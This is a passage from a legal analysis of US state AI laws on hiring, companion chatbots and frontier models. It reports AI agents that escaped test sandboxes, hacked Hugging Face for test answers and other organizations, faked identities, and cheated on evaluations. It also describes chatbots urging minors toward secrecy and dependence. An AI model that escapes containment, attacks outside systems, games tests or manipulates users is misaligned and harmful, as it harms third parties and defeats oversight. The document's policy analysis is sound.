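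The word "effect" gives Illinois the broadest harm test of the four states. Unlike in Texas, a rejected woman would not need to show that the distribution company intended to discriminate. She could build her case on its hiring rate for women, which is half its rate for men and well below the four-fifths rule of thumb.

She would not automatically win. Illinois courts often look to federal decisions when they apply the state's act, and federal law lets an employer justify a disparate impact. The company might argue that its software favored experience running a night shift, which the job required. HB 3773 does not mention this defense or clearly rule it out.

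The bill also sets no threshold for how much the AI must contribute. The company would gain nothing by showing that the manager read five files carefully or had authority to ignore the ranking, though those facts could decide the case in Virginia or California. The ranking's influence could still matter as evidence. If the manager had routinely hired from the bottom of the list, the company could argue that the manager, not the software, produced the gap.

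A court would probably read the ban as covering job applicants, even though it protects "employees" and most applicants are not yet employees. It would make little sense for legislators to list recruitment and hiring if they meant to leave applicants out.

HB 3773 also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. Restricting a particular input is unusual among AI laws. Where neighborhoods are segregated, software that prefers applicants from certain zip codes can sort people by race without any data on race. Banning this proxy still leaves others, such as the high school someone attended.

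Employers must also give notice when they use AI for any of the listed purposes. The bill left the timing and form of that notice to rules from the state's Department of Human Rights. Someone can file a charge with the department, and may eventually take the employer to court, but only if she first suspects discrimination. Connecticut's notice rules, by contrast, leave enforcement to the attorney general.

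The subject and party tests limit HB 3773. It would not cover a landlord or lender whose software had the same effect, or the vendor that built the employer's ranking tool, unless the vendor used the tool on its own workforce. Other parts of the Human Rights Act prohibit discrimination in housing and credit, but they do not require anyone to disclose the use of AI. HB 3773 does not require bias testing, though employers have a reason to test because they can be liable for effects they did not intend.

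### Utah: "high-risk" conversations

Utah applies the term "high-risk" to conversations with AI. The state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 required people in licensed occupations, such as doctors and accountants, to disclose when a client was dealing with generative AI. In 2025, Senate Bill 226 limited that duty to a "high-risk artificial intelligence interaction".

The term covers interactions in which generative AI collects sensitive information, such as health, financial or biometric data. It also covers those in which the AI gives personalized advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision, including medical, mental-health, legal and financial advice. The consumer-protection agency can add other uses by rule.

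Colorado's 2024 act and Utah both define "high-risk" in terms of important decisions, but different people make them. Colorado's definition covered decisions that a company made about a person, such as whether to lend her money. Utah's typically concerns decisions that a person makes for herself after talking to the system, such as whether to stop taking a medicine. Neither discrimination nor actual harm is part of Utah's definition.

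The distribution company's ranking would fall outside the Utah provision because the applicants never converse with the software and it gives them no advice. If the company replaced it with a chatbot that interviewed each applicant and asked about health conditions, the conversation would look more like a high-risk interaction. But the duty applies to people who provide services in a licensed occupation, and a company interviewing job applicants is not providing them such a service. The rejected women would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

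A medical example gives the opposite result. Suppose a Salt Lake City clinic's chatbot advises a patient to double his dose of a blood thinner. That is a high-risk interaction in Utah, and the clinic's doctors would have to disclose that he was talking to AI. Under Colorado's 2024 act, the same chatbot would not have been high-risk, because nobody had decided whether he could get health care or on what terms.

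Utah's bill requires the clinic to disclose that the chatbot is AI, but not to test its advice or have a doctor check it. If the patient bled internally after following the advice, he might have a malpractice claim, but the clinic would have complied with the disclosure rule as long as he knew he was talking to a machine. The bill also protects a business from enforcement of the disclosure rules if the chatbot clearly identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout the conversation.

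Someone who puts the same question to a general-purpose chatbot at home gets less protection. A business outside the licensed occupations must disclose its use of generative AI in a consumer transaction only if the customer clearly asks. The patient may be at greater risk without a doctor involved, but the general disclosure rule depends on the provider's occupation as well as on the advice. Utah shares one idea with Connecticut: a business accused of violating the state's consumer-protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement.

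## Chatbot laws: harms that involve no decision

Suppose a 14-year-old in Denver talks to a chatbot for hours every night. It tells her it understands her better than her parents do, asks her to keep their conversations secret, and plays along when she writes about hurting herself. She is in danger, but nobody has decided whether to give her a job, a loan or a home, so her case fails the subject test in every decision-based law. If the chatbot would talk the same way to any child, her case also fails a harm test based on discrimination.

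Adding chatbots to the definition of "consequential decision" would have done little for her. The rights attached to that term let people learn why a decision went against them and ask for a human review, but her case involved no decision. Colorado's 2026 act also excludes some chat technology from ADMT, and the Texas ban on AI that encourages self-harm applies only if the company intended that result.

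Legislators responded with separate statutes, each covering a newly defined type of product. Colorado's legislature passed its ADMT act and its chatbot bill three days apart in May 2026. The chatbot bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), added its own definitions to the section of the state code that defines "consequential decision" but did not change that one. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor, argued that chatbots had no legal duty to consider a user's well-being and that "right now Colorado law has nothing to say about that," according to The Center Square's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots*. He overstated the gap, because a family could already sue for negligence, though only after a child was hurt.

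### Four definitions of a chatbot

New York passed the first of these laws, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (State of New York, 2025), in May 2025. California followed in October with SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), the first with protections specifically for young people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second, much broader New York law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), on October 28, 2026.

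| Law | What makes a product covered | Harms named | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 2025, in force since November 2025 | A design that simulates a sustained human relationship in three listed ways | Suicide and self-harm | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Human-like responses and the capability to meet a user's social needs | Suicide and self-harm; for known minors, sexual content | Anyone injured by a violation; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
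| Colorado HB 26-1263, from January 2027 | Open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation | Suicide and self-harm; for minors, also sexual content and emotional dependence | Attorney general; $5,000 per violation in the version the House passed in April |
| New York 2026, from January 2027 | Generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language | Twelve "unsafe" features for minors, including flattery, secrecy and help with self-harm | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |

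New York's 2025 definition is the easiest to avoid. It covers only systems that remember earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, ask emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the statute joins these conditions with "and", a company could remove the unprompted questions and argue that the law no longer applied, even if its chatbot kept talking to a suicidal user every night. California's definition depends on what a product can do, so it doesn't have this weakness.

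The 2026 New York law covers almost any chatbot that a consumer can hold a conversation with. It incorporates the 2025 definition of an "AI companion" but not the exclusions that came with it.

The laws also differ in whether they address dependence. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a summary of the bill for legislators, says SB 243's sponsors aimed it at the "emotional manipulation risks" of companion chatbots, but nothing in the bill forbids a chatbot from making a child dependent on it. The closest provision requires a reminder to known minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and are not talking to a human. Colorado requires companies to take measures against statements to minors that simulate emotional dependence, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026),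 a summary of the enacted bill. New York's 2026 law bans encouraging minors to keep secrets or isolate themselves. The Denver girl would need one of these two laws, because her chatbot could comply with SB 243 by giving her a hotline number and then continue behaving as it had before.

### A 15-year-old's death and ChatGPT

On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that brings cases against technology companies, announced three lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco County Superior Court. One is a claim that the company's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old who used ChatGPT. No court appears to have ruled on the claim.

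Two of the four laws can't apply to the case because they take effect only in January 2027. But ChatGPT is a good test of all four definitions because it is a general assistant that people use for homework and coding as well as companionship.

ChatGPT probably meets California's definition. It answers in a human-like way, can remember earlier conversations, and is capable of serving as someone's confidant, even if most people never use it that way. SB 243 excludes a bot used "only" for purposes such as productivity or technical assistance, but ChatGPT has many other uses.

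It is uncertain whether New York's 2025 law covers ChatGPT. OpenAI could deny that it designed ChatGPT to simulate a human relationship or to ask unprompted emotional questions. It could also rely on an exclusion for systems "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical assistance. New York's 2026 law would cover ChatGPT, because its similar exclusion applies only to systems that cannot respond on other topics.

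ChatGPT probably meets Colorado's definition too. OpenAI could argue that the product primarily writes and analyzes rather than simulates conversation, but users get nearly all of that writing and analysis by conversing with it.

A company whose chatbot meets a law's definition can still win in court. SB 243 bars a company from offering a companion chatbot unless it "maintains a protocol" for preventing suicidal content. If a company had a reasonable protocol but its chatbot failed to follow it, the company could argue that it had complied. The user's family would answer that a protocol that doesn't work is not a protocol for "preventing" suicidal content. SB 243's other protections for minors apply only if the company knows the user is a minor.

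California has since added stronger duties through SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the bill is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. Companies must limit how long minors can talk to chatbots, write safety plans, and alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill, which will make it harder for the company to argue that ChatGPT is just a work tool. California's September legislation also requires developers to assess risks to children and undergo an independent audit, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

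The family's suit over the 15-year-old does not depend on any of these definitions, because negligence law covers any product. Nor do the suits that attorneys general in eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, filed against OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated their suits and used the same outside lawyers but filed separately. The states accuse OpenAI of violating consumer-protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. Older law lets them sue without arguing over whether ChatGPT is a "companion", but they have to prove that OpenAI did something unlawful. Under a chatbot statute, the lack of a crisis protocol can itself be a violation.

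### Support bots and game characters

Suppose an airline's customer-service bot runs on a general-purpose model, and a stranded 16-year-old types that she wants to die. SB 243 and New York's 2025 law exclude bots used only for customer service. Colorado excludes software "primarily designed" to help with purchases and customer support. None of the three requires the airline to have a crisis protocol, although its bot may be able to discuss suicide at length.

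New York's 2026 law excludes a customer-service bot only if the bot cannot respond on topics outside customer service. An airline that wants the exclusion must restrict what its bot can talk about. This is better for a 16-year-old user than a rule based on the bot's purpose, because her risk depends on what the bot can say to her.

California applies a similar condition to video games but not to customer service. When an Assembly committee analyzed SB 243 in July 2025, the bill excluded only customer-service bots. Legislators later added exclusions for business tools, some voice-activated speakers, and game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.

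A video game blacksmith that uses generative AI to chat with players about swords would be exempt in California and probably in Colorado. New York's 2026 law has no exclusion for games. It bans responses that suggest to minors that the system is a "real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or has human emotions. If the blacksmith tells a 12-year-old that his back is sore, the studio may have violated the law. The studio could use scripted dialogue for minors instead, but it is hard to see what harm that would prevent.

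The Colorado General Assembly changed several exclusions as it considered the bill. Its *House Floor Amendment* limited the exclusion for single-topic tools to those that cannot produce sexual content or keep up a dialogue about self-harm. Its *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* added an exclusion for a chat feature inside another program, such as a writing helper in a word processor. The feature must not be designed for emotional companionship, and it must not be "a conversational artificial intelligence service". That last condition is circular, because the exclusion is supposed to help determine which products are conversational AI services.

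### Colorado's draft rules

The draft rules that the Colorado Department of Law published in August 2026 clarify many of these terms. A service would count as open to the general public even if users must sign up or pay, but not if a company offers it only to its own staff. A business tool is more likely to qualify for an exclusion if its maker sells it mainly to companies and ordinary consumers can't access it. Under this test, the public version of ChatGPT would be covered, while a version built for one company's accountants might not be. To decide whether the video-game exclusion applies, the department would consider, among other factors, whether the chatbot is the main or only part of the game. That should make it harder for a company to avoid the act by calling its companion app a game.

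The department would judge whether a product is "designed to simulate emotional companionship" partly by whether it remembers users and lets them give it a name or a backstory. It would also consider whether the company "failed to address" sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users. A company could therefore lose an exclusion for behavior it never intended but did nothing about. This suits the harm, since a chatbot can become a child's closest confidant without anyone planning it, but it stretches the usual meaning of "designed".

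The draft would also bar companies from relying only on the age users give, or from treating someone as an adult because an age check was inconclusive. They would have to consider other clues, such as repeated mentions of high school.

A chatbot's memory of past conversations would be off by default for minors. The department would consider whether companies had tested whether their chatbots tell children to keep secrets, withdraw from their parents or see the chatbot as the only one able to understand them. The Denver girl's chatbot did almost exactly these things in their conversations.

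The act requires "technically feasible" measures against sexual content for minors, and the draft lists "choosing not to deploy" the service among the alternatives the department may consider. A company can always decline to release a product, so this factor could turn a limited duty into something close to a guarantee. The department would weigh it alongside others, such as competitors' safeguards.

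Companies must also report each year on how they handle suicidal users, using evidence-based methods to measure the risk. The draft suggests established screening questionnaires, such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. EPIC and its allies urged the department in October to strengthen the rules. The department does not appear to have adopted a final version.

### Free speech, and who is left out

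The constitutional objection is that a chatbot's answers are speech and that the state may not choose which ones a teenager hears. This objection has some precedent. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. A California Senate committee noted in its analysis of SB 243 that courts had blocked two related state laws.

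There is less law on chatbots themselves. In May 2025, the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit over a 14-year-old's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the case.

SB 243 and New York's 2025 law are easier to defend than the newer laws because they mostly require notices and crisis protocols. New York's 2026 law is harder to defend because it bans responses to minors that the chatbot presents as personal opinions. Its supporters can answer that it regulates the design of a product sold to children, and that adults can still use the banned features. But adults must first pass an age check, because the law bars those features for each user until the company establishes that the user is not a minor.

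A broad definition does little damage when the duties are light. Lawyers for businesses object that the definitions are too broad, and VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter correctly warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that SB 243's definition could include assistants with innocuous purposes. But a homework helper can display a hotline number without becoming less useful.

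The same reply doesn't work for New York's 2026 law, which imposes much heavier duties. It bans chatbots from using information about a minor's health that they obtained more than 12 hours earlier. A chatbot that left peanuts out of a recipe because a teenager had mentioned a peanut allergy the day before would seem to violate it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the law's broad or undefined terms leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

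Other gaps depend on the user's age. A suicidal 19-year-old is covered by the notice and crisis protocol requirements in all three states, but not by New York's ban on flattery and secrecy or Colorado's measures against dependence. Legislators can legally do more to protect children, and many adults would resent the state deciding how warmly a chatbot may speak to them, but people can still be vulnerable after they turn 18.

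When legislators write a law for one kind of product, they can choose duties that fit it, such as a crisis protocol for chatbots, which would make no sense for a résumé ranker. But they must also predict what the product will look like. New York's first definition described a simulated friend, and within 18 months the state had added one broad enough to cover a general assistant, a game character or an airline's support bot.

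## Frontier-model laws: "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident"

Unlike chatbot laws, which depend on the kind of product a company offers, frontier-model laws depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model and how much damage the model could do. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. These laws don't require a decision about a particular person, so the lack of one no longer rules out the hospital break-in, but the case must still meet the tests for computing power and damage.

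### Three states, one set of definitions

The three laws define their main terms in nearly identical words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one "core regulatory template". The definitions below come from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the amended New York text from the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

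A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Catastrophic risk means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

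- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, lawful federal activity, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

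A critical safety incident is an event that a frontier developer must report to the state. There are four kinds:

- **Weight theft:** someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of the model, causing death or bodily injury.
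- **Deception:** the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It must do so in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone suffers harm.

The states differ more in what they do with the definitions.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
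|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that it occurred | 72 hours after having facts to support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
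| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states, a developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

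### What developers must do

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects its models' weights and responds to incidents. With each new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

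Each company chooses the safeguards in its framework, since the states don't set a safety standard for it. The attorney general can fine a company for not following those safeguards. That gives companies a reason to promise little, although anyone can read the framework and criticize a weak one. The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

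Illinois is the only one of the three that requires an outside audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California would have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips" and its attorney general's suspicions. From 2028, Illinois will require a developer to give an auditor with no financial interest in the company access to the unredacted documents, and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or remove materials, which could make a disputed finding hard to support later.

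The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks and risk summaries, not the section on reporting incidents. An auditor would still see whether the company followed its own procedures for identifying incidents, because the framework has to describe those procedures.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, as part of "an emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model emerging. Both descriptions are fair, because a company can use one set of definitions in all three states but must track different deadlines, agencies and paperwork. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois audit has "no analog" in the other two laws.

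### California: from liability to disclosure

California first tried a much stricter approach with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines this as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The causes included a model giving precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, even if a human carried out the attack.

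The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and to some costly modified versions. Before training one, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The penalties were also tied to actual harm. According to *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer whose model killed or injured someone or damaged property could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense.

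Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system is used in "high-risk environments" or "involves critical decision-making". Those are roughly the tests in decision-based laws such as Colorado's, under which a model's ability to help build a weapon is irrelevant.

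Governor Newsom's point about small models was stronger. Yet SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047. In place of SB 1047's duty of care, mandatory shutdown capability and ban on unsafe releases, it has duties to publish, report and tell the truth. A developer can therefore release a model that contributes to a disaster without violating SB 53, if it followed its framework and made the required disclosures. The victims could still sue under other laws.

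SB 53 became narrower in its last two months. The committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes a version that required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, even if no one was hurt. They also had to report loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and deception by a model even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a model could create such a risk just by assisting in a cyberattack.

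By September, legislators had removed all of that to address opponents' concerns. They had also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. One change expanded the bill's reach by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50. The committee's September analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, though some groups may not have had time to respond to the amendments.

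### New York: from safety incidents to California's text

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The version in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) would have barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

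Governor Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she promised published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the new version replaced much of the text with California's.

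The amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases and the coverage of distilled models. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and added a requirement that large developers register with the state and pay for the office that oversees them.

The next table compares when developers would have had to report a theft or an unrequested action by a model that caused less damage than the floor.

| Version | Damage floor | Theft of weights | A model acting without a request |
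|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Mass casualties or $500 million | If it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | If it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm |
| RAISE as passed, June 2025 | 100 people or $1 billion | If it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | If it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 people or more than $1 billion | Always | If a loss of control caused injury or financial damage, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls |
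| Current text in all three states | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | If it results in death or injury | If a loss of control causes death or injury, or if the model's deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

### AI agents that escaped their tests

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) summarizes the company's account. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access. The models exploited a previously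 unknown flaw to get online and then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

Anthropic then disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organizations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). On August 5, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported further cases from OpenAI and the British government's AI safety lab. One agent faked identities to plant malware, and another broke into a real website.

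Of the three laws, only SB 53 was in force at the time, but their definitions match, so a similar escape in January 2027 should be classified the same way in New York and Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly qualify as large frontier developers. It makes no difference that one of OpenAI's models was unreleased, because the definition of a frontier model depends on its training, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

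The weight-theft category does not cover what OpenAI's agents did, because they took test answers rather than a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt. Even if an agent had copied its own weights to a server abroad, OpenAI would have had nothing to report under this category until someone died or was injured.

**Catastrophic harm.** The break-in fits two of the listed causes, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the $1 billion damage floor excludes it. If the break-in cost Hugging Face $5 million, more than 200 like it would have to count as one incident to pass the floor. A regulator could argue that a catastrophic risk can materialize in part, so smaller harm is enough. A court would probably disagree, because the floor is part of what makes the risk catastrophic.

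None of the laws defines "**loss of control**." Most people would use the phrase for an agent that escapes a sandbox and attacks an uninvolved company, but the legal category requires death or bodily injury. Under SB 53's July 2025 wording, Hugging Face's repair costs would probably have been enough to meet the harm requirement.

**Deception** is the only category that might apply, and it has three parts. The first is whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the problem, and Arnold and Llerena point out that public accounts don't show whether the agents tried to hide what they did. An agent that faked identities to fool outsiders would not meet this part unless it also deceived its developer.

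The second part excludes behavior that an evaluation was "designed to elicit". OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not an attack on a real company, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

The event must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, because most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the possible damage and this incident caused little. The evidence may be stronger than they suggest, because the legislature listed autonomous cyberattacks and evading control as causes of catastrophe, and the agents did both in one episode, against a real target and without instructions. Still, one hacked platform is far from $1 billion in damage, and a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to report.

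The answer would have been clearer under New York's original bill. Its list of safety incidents included a frontier model acting on its own without a user's request, and the critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI's agents acted without such a request and caused such a failure. The company would have had to report the episode within 72 hours if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and that evidence seems about as strong as it could be.

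SB 1047 was slightly less clear, since the incident itself had to increase the risk. An escape that engineers quickly contain may not increase the risk, even if they learn from it that the risk was already higher than they had thought.

SB 53 still has some effect when an escape isn't reportable. OpenAI must follow its own framework, which has to cover risks from models that get around oversight during internal use. The company must also send California a summary of any assessment of those risks. Hugging Face could have filed a report, because the state accepts reports from the public, but officials don't have to review them.

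In California, the summaries of internal-use assessments may not reach anyone who can act on them. The state's law lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. New York's law explicitly lets its office share such summaries with other government bodies.

Even a mandatory incident report would reveal little, because it needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, such as how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. OpenAI's voluntary account went beyond the required minimum in some respects, but companies can choose what to leave out of such accounts.

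### Harm that neither kind of law covers

Suppose 12 patients die after the hospital break-in because ambulances have to drive farther, and the hospital loses $90 million. Decision-based laws still don't cover the attack. The frontier-model laws don't require anyone to report it either, because 12 deaths and $90 million are well below their thresholds. The loss-of-control category requires only one death, but it doesn't apply because the model did what the intruder wanted and nobody lost control of it.

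More deaths might not change the result. If the intruder shut down several hospitals and 60 people died, the harm would exceed the casualty floor, but a human would still have directed the attack. Under the current definition, a cyberattack counts only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight, and expert-level help from the model counts only for weapons such as nerve gas or a pathogen. The model's help would have counted under SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53. A regulator could still argue that the intruder's oversight wasn't "meaningful", especially if he left an agent to carry out the attack unattended.

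The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates. Suppose a frontier model, running without supervision, cheats 100,000 people out of $15,000 each. The losses total $1.5 billion, and theft by false pretense is a listed cause, but 100,000 separate frauds are probably not one incident. They could well have counted as a "scheme, or course of conduct" under the July wording.

The committee's September analysis describes other gradual harms that don't fit any listed cause, including mass job losses, propaganda, and failures that spread because many hospitals or banks rely on the same few models. A decision-based law might help one worker whom an employer's software selects for dismissal, but it would do nothing about an industry that stops hiring.

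Some dangerous systems are too small or too specialized for the three laws to cover. In one experiment the committee describes, researchers altered an AI drug-design system to favor toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in under six hours. The laws cover only foundation models, which must be adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so they wouldn't cover a system built only to design molecules, no matter how much computing power its developer had used.

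The threshold also leaves out general-purpose models that developers train more efficiently. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure, and its regulators can also consider a model's capabilities and number of users. The committee acknowledged that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the threshold every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change it. The department's review doesn't cover the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident.

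Smaller companies above the computing threshold have lighter duties. A startup with $2 billion from investors and $80 million in sales would have to report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. It would not need to write a safety framework or publish risk assessments. The penalty sections in California and New York name only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what either attorney general could do under these laws if the startup failed to report an incident.

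### Arguments for and against high floors

Supporters of a high threshold argue that states should focus on new dangers. California's working group on frontier models, which Newsom convened after the veto, advised legislators to focus on risks beyond those of earlier technology, such as search engines. Fraud and hacking were crimes before frontier models existed, and the police and courts already deal with them, but there is no comparable system for a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen.

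A simple threshold is also practical because a company can work out before training whether it will exceed 10^26 operations, which it can't do with a test based on how dangerous the finished model turns out to be. High floors also spare small companies and keep a state agency from sorting through thousands of minor reports. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with "structured transparency" to build the evidence for later rules. The political argument is that Newsom vetoed the bill with liability and signed the one without it.

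These arguments support a high harm threshold for safety planning better than for incident reporting. It makes sense to require an expensive safety framework only for the worst risks, because the company writes it before anything has happened and can consider disasters that may never occur. A high threshold makes less sense for incident reports, because officials would learn that a model had killed 51 people even if the developer didn't report it. As Arnold and Llerena argue, reporting rules are most useful for events that officials wouldn't otherwise learn about, such as a stolen model or an escaped agent that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

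Reporting also takes little effort. Arnold and Llerena propose broad reporting rules for short notices and narrower ones for more demanding disclosures. The duty to report would depend on whether an event was unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or exposed a security failure.

A badly drafted lower threshold would bring in many trivial events. The evaluation group METR, quoted by Arnold and Llerena, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every attempt within 72 hours, regulators could easily miss the escape from the sandbox among hundreds of reports of bogus test answers. Developers might also test less to have less to report. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine less urgent events into periodic, anonymized reports, and would set minimum requirements for risk assessments so that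 a company couldn't avoid reporting problems by not looking for them.

New York could possibly try something like this without another bill. The amended RAISE Act lets the new office write rules and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. Developers would probably argue that the office can't use that power to get around the definition of a critical safety incident. But the office could start by asking for more detail after reportable incidents, which the act specifically mentions, and then propose a short, confidential notice for escapes that cause no injury.

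## AI agents: which of their harms the definitions cover

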